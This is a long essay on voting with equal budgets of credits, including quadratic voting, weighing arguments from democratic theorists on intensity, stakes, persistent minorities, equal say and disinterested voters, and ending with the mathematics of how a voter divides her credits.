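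An equal budget deals with the first two reasons fairly directly. Anyone can claim to care, but spending credits on one issue leaves fewer votes for others, so voters have a reason to report their priorities honestly. No judge has to certify that a minority feels intensely, because the minority prevails if it spends enough and the majority does not. Smith could use his credits to stay in tonight and have less say over the next few evenings. The method depends on there being other evenings to vote on, because on a ballot with a single issue everyone would spend the whole budget and the result would be the same as under majority rule.

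### Power in proportion to stakes

Dahl's problem concerns how strongly people feel about a decision, whereas Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, start from how much it affects them. They argue that people's power over any decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. On this view, equal votes are right only when stakes are roughly equal.

They point out that nobody applies equal power to every decision. If democracy were only a matter of equal power, the whole world would vote on every important decision. Instead, a town's residents decide its affairs, and outsiders have no vote. They argue that individual rights follow the same pattern, because a person has by far the largest stake in what she thinks and where she lives, and so ought to decide those things alone.

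Brighouse and Fleurbaey give three arguments for the principle. One is from equal respect, which people usually take to support one person, one vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think it does so only when stakes are similar. A rule shows people with a great deal at stake too little respect if it lets people with little at stake overrule them. Another argument is from autonomy. People have more control over their own lives if they have more power over the decisions that affect them most, while an equal say in everything would give everyone the same small degree of control.

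Their remaining argument is about results. If the weight of each voter's ballot equals the amount she stands to gain or lose, the total weight on each side equals the total gain or loss on that side, so the vote always picks the option that does more good overall. In the earlier example of three projects, in each of which two groups gain 100 apiece and a third loses 300, every project would fail by 300 to 200. The weights can also count a gain to a badly off person for more than the same gain to a well-off one. Voting is still necessary when everybody's stakes are known, because the size of a person's stake doesn't show which option she thinks serves her interests.

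This is a weaker argument for credits than it may seem. Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes by human flourishing, as a theory of justice would assess it, and say that feeling strongly is not enough to earn more power. Credits instead record what voters choose to spend. A fan who puts every credit on the name of a football stadium would gain influence under a credit scheme, but not under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle. An equal budget also matches power to stakes only within one person's ballot, since everyone gets the same credits however much the measures affect them. Finally, Brighouse and Fleurbaey think citizens have comparable stakes in most general elections, and they accept equal votes there. Their case for unequal power is strongest for separate decisions that affect some people much more than others, and most proposals would use credits for such decisions.

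Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, also accept unequal weights, but they object to Brighouse and Fleurbaey's measure for setting them and defend a different one, again on the basis of personal autonomy.

One person, one vote already gives some extra weight to people with high stakes, because people who care little often don't vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey give the example of a minority of 40 per cent with high stakes facing a majority of 60 per cent with low stakes. If the whole minority votes, it wins when more than a third of the majority abstains. But abstention is an unreliable guide to people's stakes, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey warn that it can leave important interests under-represented.

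### A minority that always loses

Defenders of credits rely most heavily on the case of a persistent minority. Suppose that 100 voters split 60 to 40 in the same way on ten issues. With one vote each per issue, the 40 lose every time. Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that a purely majoritarian view of democracy conflicts with political equality in such cases. Everyone has the same ballot, but belonging to a larger group is a source of power that members of a persistent minority lack.

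The usual remedies for a permanent minority do not help much. Casella, Laslier and Macé (2017), in *Democracy for Polarized Committees*, note that with a fixed split of 60 to 40, a veto or a supermajority rule would block every decision. Legislators in the minority cannot gain by trading favours either, because the majority wins without their votes. Some constitutions reserve offices for particular ethnic or religious groups, but these provisions are hard to enforce and adapt badly when society changes. A budget of votes treats all voters identically and does not require the state to say who belongs to which group.

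If each of the 100 voters now has ten credits to spend at the quadratic price, and everyone puts one credit on each issue, the 40 still lose all ten issues by 60 to 40. If the 40 all put their ten credits on the same issue, they cast about 3.16 votes each and win it by about 126 to 60, but they lose the other nine. They could win as many as four issues against a majority that keeps spreading its credits evenly. Dividing their credits equally among four issues gives them about 63 votes on each, but dividing them among five gives them only about 57.

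Whether the minority should win any of them is a separate question. If everyone cares equally about every issue, each minority victory pleases 40 people and disappoints 60, and Dahl's argument about intensity does not justify that result. Casella and colleagues make this assumption in their model and defend minority victories as a matter of fairness. If each additional win adds less to a person's well-being than the one before, total well-being is higher when the two groups share the wins. For example, if a person's well-being is the square root of the number of issues he or she wins, the total is about 190 when the majority wins all ten and about 228 when the minority wins three.

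The minority's gains are not secure, however. If the 60 know which issue the 40 have chosen, they can win it by spending about 4.5 credits each, which gives them about 127 votes. They still have 5.5 credits each for the other nine issues, which they can win with almost any vote because the 40 have no credits left. This defence takes fewer credits under the quadratic rule than under a linear one, where the 40 could put 400 votes on one issue and the 60 would need to spend about 6.7 credits each to stop them. The quadratic rule discourages voters from concentrating their credits, so it also weakens a minority whose best hope is to concentrate them.

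Much depends, then, on what each side expects the other to do. The 60 have enough credits to guard two issues at 4.5 credits each, but not three. If the 40 secretly pick one issue at random, they will win it at least eight times out of ten. If they pick two at random and split their credits evenly, they cast about 89 votes on each. The majority can then guard four issues, and the minority wins 1.2 issues on average. Casella and colleagues compare the situation to hide-and-seek and to the Colonel Blotto game, in which two commanders distribute soldiers over several battlefields and either could win by learning the other's plan. In their system, the votes a person casts on an issue are proportional to the credits spent on it, and minorities in their laboratory committees won between a quarter and a third of the issues.

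In a large electorate, the minority also has to agree on which issue to target. If each of the 40 picked an issue alone and at random, about four of them would choose each one, and their 13 or so votes would lose to the majority's 60. If one issue plainly mattered most to the minority, its members could all settle on it without discussion, but the majority would also expect them to choose it. In this example the 60 agree about everything, so they could defend that issue without giving up anything elsewhere. A majority divided over some of the other nine issues would have to take credits away from those disputes to defend it, and might let the minority win.

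## The case that equality requires one vote on each decision

An equal budget lets a citizen give her vote more weight on one decision by giving it less on others. Anyone who thinks that equality has to hold on each decision separately will reject that trade. If a country votes to go to war, every citizen has to pay for the war and some have to fight in it. A citizen can then ask why another voter's opinion counted twice as much as hers, and it does not seem enough to reply that she had more say over the swimming pool. On this view, caring more about the war does not entitle anyone to more say over it.

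Under one person, one vote, a citizen can have as much weight as anybody else on every decision, and an equal budget of credits does not guarantee this. Both systems let people choose to have less weight than others. But a citizen who abstains under one person, one vote leaves all those who do vote equal, whereas a citizen who spends credits to cast ten votes on a war has more weight than those who cast five. Posner and Weyl accept that one person, one vote treats people fairly by giving everyone an equal chance to influence the result.

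The decision-by-decision view fits general elections poorly, because each citizen has one vote on a package of hundreds of policies. Someone who picks a party only for its pension policy puts her whole vote behind pensions, while someone who picks it for its defence policy has no real say on pensions. A defender can reply that a general election is a single decision about who governs, on which everyone has one vote, and that legislators then have one vote each on every bill. The view applies most directly to referendums, where citizens settle issues themselves.

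Democratic theorists widely agree that citizens should have an equal say, but they define an equal say differently, and voting with credits meets some definitions more easily than others. Most of them had ordinary elections in mind, so unless they discussed credits themselves, we can only infer from their definitions whether credits give citizens an equal say in their sense.

### An equal chance of getting one's way

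In 1996 Harry Brighouse proposed a test of whether citizens have equal influence available to them. An imaginary observer estimates each citizen's probability of getting their way, assuming that everybody takes part in politics and knowing nothing about what the other citizens want. Citizens have equal influence available if the observer would give each of them the same probability.

An equal budget seems to pass Brighouse's test, even on a single decision. An observer who knows only that everyone has 100 credits would give everyone the same odds. If one voter casts ten votes on the war and another casts five, the difference reflects what they want, which the observer must ignore under the test. Laurence and Sher's requirement of equal opportunity for influence is similar. However, Brighouse's test also covers political activity outside the polling station, so a country with a fair credit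 ballot could still fail if some people have far more money for campaigning.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, and after him Niko Kolodny, define equal power as an equal chance of casting the deciding vote, assuming that every possible pattern of other people's choices is equally likely. If three people have one vote each, each is decisive when the other two disagree, which happens in half the patterns. Suppose instead that each has nine credits, and one person puts all nine on a tax while the others put one each on it. Her credits give her three votes and theirs give them one each, so neither of the others can ever change the result.

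Whether this breaks the rule depends on what the patterns include. If they include only yes or no choices, with each person's number of votes already fixed, the three voters have unequal power over the tax. If they also include how many credits each person spends, all three began with the same options and the same chance. Kolodny's reason for wanting equal power favours the second reading. He objects to social hierarchy, in which some people have lasting power over others or receive more respect. The voter who spent nine credits on the tax has no such position, because she has no credits left for the other issues, while the other two have eight each.

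Abizadeh rejects the assumption that all patterns are equally likely. He measures power by what people can bring about given the preferences others actually have. By that measure, a persistent minority can lack power even with equal ballots, which makes credits easier to defend.

### Impact and influence

Ronald Dworkin distinguished two senses of political power. Impact is the effect a person has through their own vote alone, while influence also includes the effect of persuading or inducing others. A newspaper owner and her cleaner have the same impact at an election but very different influence.

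Li's *Why Egalitarian Distributive Justice Needs Equal Suffrage* explains why Dworkin rejected equal impact and equal influence as ideals in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000). He argued that equal impact does not explain what is wrong when rich people gain extra influence from their wealth. Equal influence would require limits on what people may spend on politics, which he thought unfair to those who want to devote more of their fair share of resources to it. He concluded that a society that distributes resources justly has already treated its citizens as equals and owes them no further equality of power.

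Dworkin still supported equal votes, but for a historical reason. People in modern democracies have come to see the equal ballot as a declaration that all citizens have equal standing. He thought this was reason enough to keep it, though the reason would not apply in a society that attached no such meaning to the ballot. He also pointed out that electoral districts are never exactly the same size, so some votes have more impact than others, yet nobody feels insulted. He would even have allowed districts that gave people in poorer areas extra impact. In 2011 he put the condition more generally, saying that no adult should have less impact than another for reasons that treat her life as mattering less or her opinions as less worthy of respect.

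Credits appear to meet this condition. A voter who casts five votes on the war while another casts ten has less impact because she spent credits elsewhere, which does not imply that her life or opinions are worth less. The argument from symbolism gives a weaker reason for caution, because some people would at first take unequal votes as an insult. But they could learn to see an equal budget as a sign of equal standing too, and Dworkin's view gives no deeper reason to prefer one vote on each decision.

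Li thinks there must be a deeper reason. If the symbol has no moral force, the people who fought for equal suffrage were defending something no better than a prejudice, and if it does, something must explain why. Some conventions, such as wearing black for mourning, need no further explanation, since red would do just as well if everyone agreed on it. But citizens can demand a better justification than custom for a voting rule, because it shapes laws that the state enforces. Li concludes that the equal moral standing of citizens directly supports equal votes.

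Li's argument is persuasive against plural voting, in which one class of citizens has more votes than the rest. It is weaker against credits, because they give no class more votes. A citizen who asks why someone else had more weight on the war can be told that the other person gave up votes on other issues, while she kept hers. Li's argument shows that she is owed a justification, but it doesn't show whether this one is good enough.

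### Judgement and rank

Citizens can have equal power without living in a democracy. If a constitution guaranteed everyone the same opportunity to bribe officials or start a riot, few people would call the result democratic. In 2019 the political theorist James Lindley Wilson used examples of this kind to argue that democracy requires equal authority rather than equal power. A citizen has authority when others have a duty to give weight to her judgement about what everyone ought to do. What this duty requires varies with the setting, and in a debate it means giving her a fair hearing.

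Wilson's account is the hardest of these to reconcile with credits. If two citizens have thought equally seriously about the war, their judgements seem to deserve the same weight. Credits could give one of them half the weight of the other because she also cares about housing, which is hardly a reason for others to discount her judgement about the war. But Wilson asks for equal authority over citizens' common life, which includes housing as well as war. If this requirement applies to common life as a whole, an equal budget of credits could still satisfy it.

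Zsolt Kapelner objects that a judgement can deserve weight without giving anyone a say. If a neighbour who has to get up at five asks a couple to end their party early, they should take her request seriously, but the decision is still theirs. He thinks people have a say when their contributions make up the decision. A witness may affect a verdict more than any juror, but only the jurors return it. Citizens have an equal say when they rule together and none has a superior role.

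Kapelner explains superiority with the example of a painting. Michelangelo was the main maker of the Sistine Chapel frescoes because he could revise his assistants' work until it fitted his plan, and he would have been even if they had worked longer hours. Kapelner then applies the idea to unequal votes. John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes so that informed opinion would generally prevail, which would have left everyone else in a supporting role. Extra votes for a persistent minority need not have this effect, since they may only stop its members from being junior partners. Kapelner leaves open whether minorities need extra votes.

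Credits look acceptable by Kapelner's test. A painter who could revise only the angels' hair would have a special job but not a superior one, and a citizen who spends everything on the cigarette tax is in much the same position. The test would count against credits if one group could regularly settle the most important questions because another had to spend its credits on keeping its housing. Mráz (2023) also separates political equality from equal shares of power. *Does Political Equality Require Equal Power?* criticises two views of how they are related and proposes a pluralist account instead.

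### Equal respect and shared interests

Ober (2017), in *Equality, legitimacy, interests, and preferences*, criticises quadratic voting by drawing on the social meaning of voting and its roots in ancient Greece. As Posner and Weyl summarise his argument, all citizens have the same interest on many questions, such as national defence. Quadratic voting adds up differences in intensity, so it has no benefit when everyone's preferences are equally intense. Ober also argues that unequal votes violate the equal respect that democracy requires, and that this could lead to civil strife.

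Posner and Weyl doubt that people ever have identical interests. Even on defence, citizens disagree about when violence is justified and how much of a threat other countries pose. They add that voters who know more than others could buy more votes. When everyone wants the same result, quadratic voting should do at least as well as one person, one vote in the best case, because voters could always agree to cast one vote each. Posner and Weyl also point out that Ober himself argued in 2013 for giving experts more weight on questions in their field. His methods rely on other people's esteem or an objective standard to identify the experts, while quadratic voting lets any citizen claim expertise by paying for it, which Posner and Weyl consider more egalitarian.

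The weakness in this reply is that the people who buy the most votes may be confident and wrong. In the best case, voters judge their own knowledge accurately, but the pricing rule does not make them do so. Posner and Weyl acknowledged in 2017 that nobody had formally analysed quadratic voting where interests are partly shared and some voters are better informed than others. On respect, they repeat their argument that formally equal rules can have very unequal effects.

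Ober objects to voting with money. According to Posner and Weyl, he had no objection to an artificial currency that people spread over several decisions, even for large political choices. But his point about shared interests seems to apply to credits as well, although he did not draw that conclusion. Suppose two citizens have the same interest in their country's defence. One faces eviction, so she puts 80 of her 100 credits on a rent measure and 20 on a defence measure, which gives her about four and a half votes on defence. The other owns his home and has few other worries, so he puts all 100 credits on defence and gets ten votes, more than twice as many as she has.

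The tenant does get more say over rent, and she may be happy with the exchange. But if the country needs the best collective judgement about defence, it has no reason to give her opinion less weight. This is a serious argument for equal votes on questions of common interest, but a much weaker one for questions such as rent control, where people have different amounts at stake. A country could use credits only for questions where the stakes differ, but voters would then have to agree on which questions those are, and Posner and Weyl's disagreement with Ober about defence suggests that they might not.

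### Enough of a say

Bengtson and Nielsen (2025), in *Having enough of a say*, defend one person, one vote from the premise that everyone should have enough of a say, whether or not it is equal. They argue that this premise still supports equal votes because political influence is a positional good, meaning that its value to one person depends on how much others have. A master's degree is worth more in the job market if the other applicants have bachelor's degrees than if they have doctorates. Likewise, a person with one vote is a dictator if nobody else has any, but has the least say if everyone else has two.

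In one of Bengtson and Nielsen's examples, two people decide how to divide a cake. If one has 51 per cent of the votes, the other's 49 per cent is worth no more than 1 per cent would be. Bengtson and Nielsen infer that people with less than an equal share of influence are unlikely to have enough.

The example depends on there being only two voters. In a country of five million, a second vote for one randomly chosen person hardly seems to leave everyone else with too little say. Bengtson and Nielsen reply that if the extra vote is too small to threaten sufficiency, it is also too small to affect the usual reasons for wanting equality, such as protecting people's interests or letting them relate to one another as equals. If those reasons justify one person, one vote, the need for enough say does too.

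Bengtson and Nielsen also give a reason to prefer their own principle. A country where nobody can vote is as equal as one where everyone has one vote, but the second is clearly better. Egalitarians can answer that people should have votes and should have them equally, but Bengtson and Nielsen think this answer already relies on the idea of having enough.

Bengtson and Nielsen do not discuss credits, and their principle could count for or against voting with them. If people need enough of a say on each decision, a voter who has spent few credits on an issue may be in the same position as the person with a minority of the votes on the cake. If they need enough of a say in politics as a whole, they all have the same budget, and it is hard to see who has too little. Bengtson and Nielsen insist that nothing else, such as a higher standard of living, can make up for too little political influence.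 This rules out selling votes for money, but not exchanging influence on one political question for influence on another.

### Whether equal opportunity is the right ideal

Most arguments that permit credits assume that people with equal opportunities have no complaint if they use them differently. Wodak, in *What Is the Point of Political Equality?*, calls equal opportunity for influence the orthodox view and rejects it. Wodak starts with Australia's treatment of First Nations citizens from 1962 to 1983. They could vote in federal elections, but enrolment was optional for them and compulsory for other citizens. It is hard to say what was unjust about this if only opportunity matters, since First Nations citizens had the same chance to vote as everyone else.

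The rival ideal is that citizens should actually have equal influence. Wodak notes that many theorists mention it only to dismiss it. If the ideal applied to each decision, voting with credits would violate it whenever voters divided their budgets differently, but one person, one vote would also violate it whenever some people did not vote. Anyone who uses this ideal against credits therefore seems committed to compulsory voting.

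Estlund doubts that people should have even an equal opportunity for influence. In *Political Quality*, he points out that people who offer good reasons persuade more of their fellow citizens than people who don't, and that democratic theorists welcome this, so they can't consistently hold that unequal influence is always disrespectful. Unequal influence is insulting when it comes from contempt, as it often has, but it can exist for other reasons. A coin toss or a majority vote without any discussion would give everyone exactly equal influence, but most people would want more from politics than that. Estlund compares a debate in which one side speaks for sixty minutes and the other for fifty with one in which each side gets two minutes. The shorter debate is more equal, but the audience probably learns much less from it.

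Estlund accepts unequal influence because it can increase the total amount of political input, but he keeps equal formal rights, including the right to vote. He also rules out any inequality based on the claim that some citizens are wiser than others, because reasonable people could dispute who the wise ones are. Credits seem compatible with both conditions, since everyone has the same legal entitlement and no official ranks the voters. But his argument gives little reason to adopt them, since moving votes from one issue to another does not obviously increase the total amount of political input.

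In *One Person, at Least One Vote?*, Estlund argues that even John Rawls, whose theory of justice gives equal basic liberties priority over economic gains, considered one person, one vote a presumption that other considerations could override. Rawls wrote that under certain assumptions plural voting "may be perfectly just". The arrangement would have to be acceptable to people with fewer votes because it protected their other liberties better. Rawls also wanted to stop wealth from buying political power, but Estlund thinks this is a separate requirement that does not forbid unequal votes as such. Some scholars appear to doubt this reading, partly because of the importance Rawls gave to self-respect.

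If Estlund is right, Rawls's test would make the case for credits depend heavily on their results. A persistent minority that lost every vote on its schools or language might accept less weight on taxes in return for winning some of those votes. But a small, unpopular group might have good reason to refuse. One person, one vote protects such a group when most people are mildly tolerant of it, whereas credits would let a hostile minority put its whole budget into a measure against the group.

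## The case against treating public decisions as an exchange

Citizens could agree that equal budgets treat them as equals and still object to voting with credits. They might think a vote should express a judgement about what is best for everyone, and that credits turn it into a purchase. Equal budgets do not answer this objection, because it concerns what people are doing when they vote.

Credits appeal most to people who see politics as a kind of trade. The economist James Buchanan helped found public choice theory, which applies economics to politics. He believed people have much the same motives in politics as in markets, and he wanted political institutions to encourage exchange between citizens as much as possible. Jeffers thinks the usual objections to vote buying don't apply to credits, but he also thinks exchange can't be the whole purpose of voting.

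Jeffers starts from other institutions that guard against conflicts of interest. Judges withdraw from cases in which they have a stake, lawyers remove jurors who have ties to either side, and scientists declare their conflicts. Elections cannot shut out interested people, since one purpose of voting is to let citizens defend their interests. But on any particular question most voters have little at stake, and Jeffers thinks their judgement is worth having for the same reason that a juror's is.

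### Ten propositions and ten credits

Jeffers imagines a state ballot with ten propositions, one of which would tax electronic cigarettes and spend the revenue on health programmes. Some voters have a material interest in the tax, meaning a financial, family or health interest, such as people who use or sell e-cigarettes on one side and parents of teenagers on the other. Others, such as libertarians and anti-smoking campaigners, have an ideological interest, which Jeffers defines as a deeply held belief that threatens to cloud the voter's judgement. Everyone else is disinterested, though they may still be well informed or hold firm opinions. The line between the groups is blurred. A tariff that made avocados 2 per cent more expensive would hardly give a shopper a material interest, but a bill that changed her right to health insurance would.

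Interested voters know a lot about a narrow part of an issue. A smoker knows how hard it is to quit, and a doctor on a cancer ward sees what smoking does. A disinterested voter knows less, but she may have one friend who gave up tobacco for e-cigarettes and another who took up smoking because of them. She may also mildly dislike other people's vapour. That preference is too slight to give her a stake, but nearly everyone has one like it, and together these preferences matter.

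Under one person, one vote, she gives up nothing by voting on the tax. Now suppose every voter has ten credits to spend across the ten propositions at a linear price. A credit she spends on the tax can't be spent on the other nine propositions, and at least one of those probably affects her more. She has a good reason to skip the tax, while the smoker and the doctor have a good reason to spend heavily on it. As other voters make similar choices, people with a stake cast a larger share of the votes on every proposition.

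The effect can be large. Suppose that 50 voters out of 1,000 have a stake in the tax and all oppose it, while the other 950 favour it by 570 to 380. With one vote each, the tax passes by 570 to 430. If each of the 50 spends all ten of their credits on the tax and everyone else spends one, it fails by 880 to 570. If the 950 save their credits for other things, it fails by 500 to 0.

Jeffers applies his argument to every kind of credit scheme, but quadratic pricing weakens the effect by discouraging voters from spending everything on one issue. A disinterested voter who cares three times as much about one other proposition would still do best to spend one credit on the tax. If all 950 disinterested voters cast one vote on the tax and the 50 opponents cast about 3.16 each, the tax survives by 570 to 538. But it still fails if half of the 950 cast no vote on it. Voters who care only slightly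 would want a fraction of a vote, and if the ballot allows only whole votes, many of them will cast none.

### What disinterested voters do

Jeffers argues that disinterested voters perform three functions, each of which credits would weaken.

One purpose of public decisions is to resist concentrated interests. A limit on pollution may cost a few firms a great deal and benefit everyone else slightly. With credits, each of the many beneficiaries has something more pressing to spend on, so the firms and their employees face less opposition. Jeffers finds it paradoxical that tobacco workers, who have the most intense preferences about tobacco law, get more say over it in a credit scheme, when the same intensity would disqualify them in a courtroom. He allows that credits are better than lobbying in one way, because the contest is public and everyone can join in, but he doubts that voters will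 think much about losses that are large in total and tiny for each person.

Another function is to speak for those who cannot vote, such as children, foreigners, prisoners, animals and future generations. They have no credits, so they cannot take part in the exchange. Under one person, one vote, they or their advocates can appeal to voters who have nothing to lose by being fair to them, but with credits, those voters would have to give up influence over their own concerns to help.

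Disinterested voters have a mixed record in this role. In 2020 Californians voted to let parolees vote but rejected a measure to abolish cash bail. In 1994 they passed Proposition 187, which would have denied public services to undocumented immigrants, though it never took effect. Jeffers accepts that some groups might do better under voting with credits. Animals and the unborn have committed supporters who would spend many credits on their behalf. Prisoners and future generations mostly lack such supporters, and immigrants face committed opponents.

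The third function is to moderate proposals before they reach the ballot. Under one person, one vote, someone who drafts an e-cigarette tax needs support from people who neither smoke nor campaign against smoking, so a punitive tax is risky. Under credits, the drafter can do better with a measure that excites the people most likely to spend credits on it. Opponents also find it harder to rally the undecided, who must be willing to spend credits to vote against the measure. Jeffers expects more extreme laws on divisive subjects such as guns, abortion and drugs, though only up to a point, because a sufficiently harsh measure would give previously disinterested voters a reason to spend credits against it.

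This is the most speculative of the three. It depends on how drafters would behave under a system that few of them have used, and it assumes that one interested side dominates. If smokers and anti-smoking groups are about equally strong, a harsh proposal will provoke as much spending against it as for it.

### Preferences and judgements

In *QV or Not QV?* (2019), the American law professor Richard Hasen objects to the trade-offs that credits require voters to make. He calls them "normatively undesirable" in an abstract posted on his Election Law Blog, and also doubts that voters can make them rationally.

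A voter may think that cash bail is unjust while her own children attend a failing school. Under one person, one vote, she can support both bail reform and better schools. If she votes with credits, she must decide how much influence over the schools to give up to help strangers in jail. A citizen who believes that justice requires a law may reasonably resent having to give up influence on other issues to support it.

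But trade-offs can't be objectionable in every form. Hasen prefers cumulative voting to credits, and cumulative voting also involves trade-offs, though only between candidates in the same election. Credits make people trade unrelated questions against one another. General elections do this too, because one vote covers a whole package of policies. Hasen's objection is therefore most plausible for referendums.

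Deliberative democrats, who think democracy depends on public discussion as well as on counting votes, give a more general reason for treating votes differently from purchases. In *The Market and the Forum*, Elster (1986) argues that voting theories modelled on consumer choice confuse behaviour appropriate to a market with behaviour appropriate to a public assembly. We let shoppers buy what they like because their choices mainly affect themselves, but citizens choose laws that bind other people, who can fairly object if the choice rests on spite or prejudice.

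Preferences can also be a poor guide to what people need. Elster uses the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. People do the same when they stop wanting things they have no hope of getting. Parents who have given up on a better school might spend few credits on it, and the ballot would record that they hardly cared. Elster was writing about theories that rank preferences without measuring their intensity, but he says many of his objections would remain even if intensity could be measured.

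The alternative, which Elster takes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is to change preferences through public debate. Someone arguing in public cannot simply say that a law should pass because it suits her, so she has to appeal to the common good, and in time she may come to care about it. Elster is sympathetic but warns that the people with time for long debates are mostly privileged, and that some of them want power more than good laws. He also distinguishes two reasons for expecting voters to take part in debate. Taking part shows that they care enough to give up their time, and it makes them better informed. He remarks that charging people to vote would serve the first purpose just as well. Credits work in the same way, because they can show that a voter cares but don't improve her judgement.

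This argument also counts against ordinary ballots, which record spite and resignation as readily as credits do. And a country could hold a long public debate and then vote with credits. Unlike in an ordinary vote, though, a voter persuaded during the debate to support the e-cigarette tax would still have to decide whether supporting it was worth a credit.

Weyl has accepted part of this criticism. He and Posner promoted voting with credits in their 2018 book *Radical Markets*. In *Why I Am not a Market Radical*, an essay for RadicalxChange, he calls the book "profoundly economistic" and faults it for treating people as isolated individuals with private preferences, when their values come from the communities they belong to. But he still supports experiments with credits, and he does not conclude that votes should be impartial. He thinks conflict in modern societies comes more from people's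 different loyalties than from selfishness, and that better voting systems would take those loyalties into account.

Voters who care about one another may also need credits less. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting*, model a voter who gives weight γ to the average benefit to everyone and 1 − γ to her own. Posner and Weyl's park is worth about $47 to the average resident and costs each opponent $2. In this model, an opponent will therefore vote for the park if 47γ is greater than 2(1 − γ), that is, if γ is above about 4 per cent. If only 501 of the 11,000 opponents were that public-spirited, the park would pass without anyone having to express how strongly they felt.

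The opponents would have to know roughly how much the park meant to other people. Flanigan and colleagues show that their results weaken only gradually when voters misjudge this, and they suggest that public deliberation could make voters better informed and more public-spirited. Their model doesn't show that credits would make people more selfish. But if Jeffers is right that credits draw voters towards their own stakes, a country that adopted them would lose some of the public spirit that makes ordinary voting work better.

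### Knowledge, conviction and self-interest

Defenders of credits can reply that people who care about a question tend to know more about it. Jeffers agrees that they have more reason to learn about it, but he suspects that they look for facts that support their side. He cites 2020 research by Jianing Li and Michael Wagner, who found that uninformed people are more likely than misinformed people to change their beliefs when corrected. He also argues that disinterested voters draw on a wider range of experience, which helps groups reason well. These are reasons to want both kinds of voter, but they do not show that disinterested voters reach better decisions. Jeffers concedes that such voters may be too ignorant or unengaged to perform the functions he gives them.

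A related reply is that interested voters have better incentives because they will live with the results. Jeffers answers that a wolf also has a strong interest in who controls the gate to the sheep pen. Interested voters' incentives depend on whether they can push the costs onto others. Residents dividing a fixed parks budget among their own neighbourhoods mostly bear the costs themselves, whereas e-cigarette sellers do not bear the health costs of a low tax. Jeffers accepts that credits would probably improve decisions when few costs fall on outsiders, everyone affected can vote and the interested sides are evenly matched.

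Moral conviction can be intense too, which is a harder problem for Jeffers. Someone who has never been near a jail may care more about cash bail than about anything else on the ballot, and credits would give her more influence over it, at the expense of people who had hardly thought about the matter. Jeffers can classify her as ideologically interested, but only if her beliefs threaten to cloud her judgement. If she reached her view by weighing everyone's interests fairly, she is the impartial voter he wants to protect, and credits serve her well. Credits do discourage impartial voters whose views are mild. That is still a loss, because most people's opinions on most propositions are mild, but it is smaller than losing impartial judgement in general.

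Studies differ on whether voters are impartial under one person, one vote. Bechtel and Liesch (2020), in *Reforms and Redistribution*, ran an experiment that varied how a reform would affect a person's own income, the country's average income and different income groups. The effect on people's own income influenced their support about twice as much as the effect on the average, though they also cared about the poor. By contrast, Kendall and Matsusaka (2025), in *The Common Good and Voter Polarization*, estimate that 74 per cent of voters on California ballot propositions from 1986 to 2020 gave significant weight to the common good. In ProMarket, they add that voters are certainly ideological as well.

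The two findings are compatible, and the Californian one is closer to Jeffers's case because it comes from real ballots with many propositions and one free vote on each. The Californian finding depends on a model that separates concern for the common good from ideological disagreement, and it can't show how the same people would vote with credits. But Jeffers's argument does not require voters to be unselfish in general. A voter who is entirely selfish about her own taxes has no selfish reason to vote either way on a question that does not affect her, so if she votes on it, she must have some other reason.

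Many disinterested people already skip such questions because reading about them takes time, even when voting uses no credits. Credits would lead more of them to skip, but nobody knows how many.

### A free vote and a bonus vote

Casella and Gelman's scheme, which gives each voter one regular vote on every proposition and a single bonus vote, meets much of this objection. The disinterested voter can vote on the e-cigarette tax without giving up anything elsewhere. If all 50 interested opponents add their bonus votes and nobody else does, the tax still passes, by 570 to 480. People who draft proposals still need the support of voters with no stake, and advocates for prisoners can still appeal to them. Voters face the trade-off that Hasen dislikes only when they choose which proposition matters most to them.

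The drawback is that intense minorities gain much less from bonus votes than from credits. A bonus vote can at most double someone's weight on a proposition, so a united minority needs more than a third of the voters to defeat a united majority that uses its bonus votes elsewhere. In the earlier example of 40 voters who lose to 60 on all ten issues, the 40 could use their bonus votes to win one issue by 80 to 60, if the majority did not use its bonus votes there. With ten credits each under quadratic voting, they could win as many as four.

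The overall gains are also modest. Casella and Gelman measure how much better a voting rule does than tossing a coin for each proposition. If voters' intensities are spread evenly from indifferent to passionate, and both sides feel equally strongly, the bonus vote improves on majority rule by this measure by about 6 per cent on a ballot of three propositions and, by their formula, by less than 4 per cent on a ballot of ten. The gain is larger when the electorate is evenly split and one side cares more, because majority rule is then little better than a coin toss, while bonus votes usually tip the result towards the side with more at stake.

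Giving voters more bonus votes would not necessarily help. Casella and Gelman show that when the two sides feel equally strongly and voters have one fewer bonus vote than there are propositions, voters do best to put all their bonus votes on the issue they care about most. On a ballot of ten propositions, each voter would cast ten votes on one and one on each of the others. The tax would then fail by 880 to 570, as it did under linear credits. Casella and Gelman prefer a single bonus vote, and they suggest making it worth less than a regular vote if most people feel strongly about most of the propositions.

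Even one bonus vote gives interested voters an advantage, because disinterested voters will nearly always use theirs elsewhere. If the 950 had favoured the tax by only 515 to 435, it would have passed by 30 votes under one person, one vote and failed by 20 with the bonus. Whether that is a fault depends on who the 50 opponents are. Jeffers has good reason to object if they sell e-cigarettes and want to protect their profits, but the bonus vote is meant to help people like former smokers who rely on e-cigarettes to stay off tobacco.

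## What an equal budget makes equal

Although an equal budget gives all voters the same means, one voter may get much more from it than another.

### How a voter divides her credits

Suppose a voter has B credits and thinks every issue on the ballot is equally close, so that one more vote has the same chance p of changing the result of each. Let u₁, u₂, … be how much each issue matters to her, and v₁, v₂, … the votes she casts on each. She wants to maximize p(u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …), but the squares of her votes cannot add up to more than B.

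If she already has v votes on an issue, one more credit buys about 1/(2v) of a vote there, which is worth pu/(2v) to her. Whenever that value differs between two issues, she can gain by moving a credit to the issue where it is higher. She stops when u/v is the same everywhere, which means that her votes are proportional to how much the issues matter to her. Since the squares of her votes add up to B, her ballot is

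v = √B · u/‖u‖

where u is the list of values she puts on the issues and ‖u‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares.

Suppose a voter with 100 credits values two issues at 3 and 4. She casts votes in proportion to those values, 6 on the first issue and 8 on the second, which uses 36 and 64 credits. Another voter with the same budget values the issues at 30 and 40. He has ten times as much at stake, but he also casts 6 and 8 votes because his values are in the same ratio. How voters spend their credits shows their relative priorities, not how much they have at stake overall.

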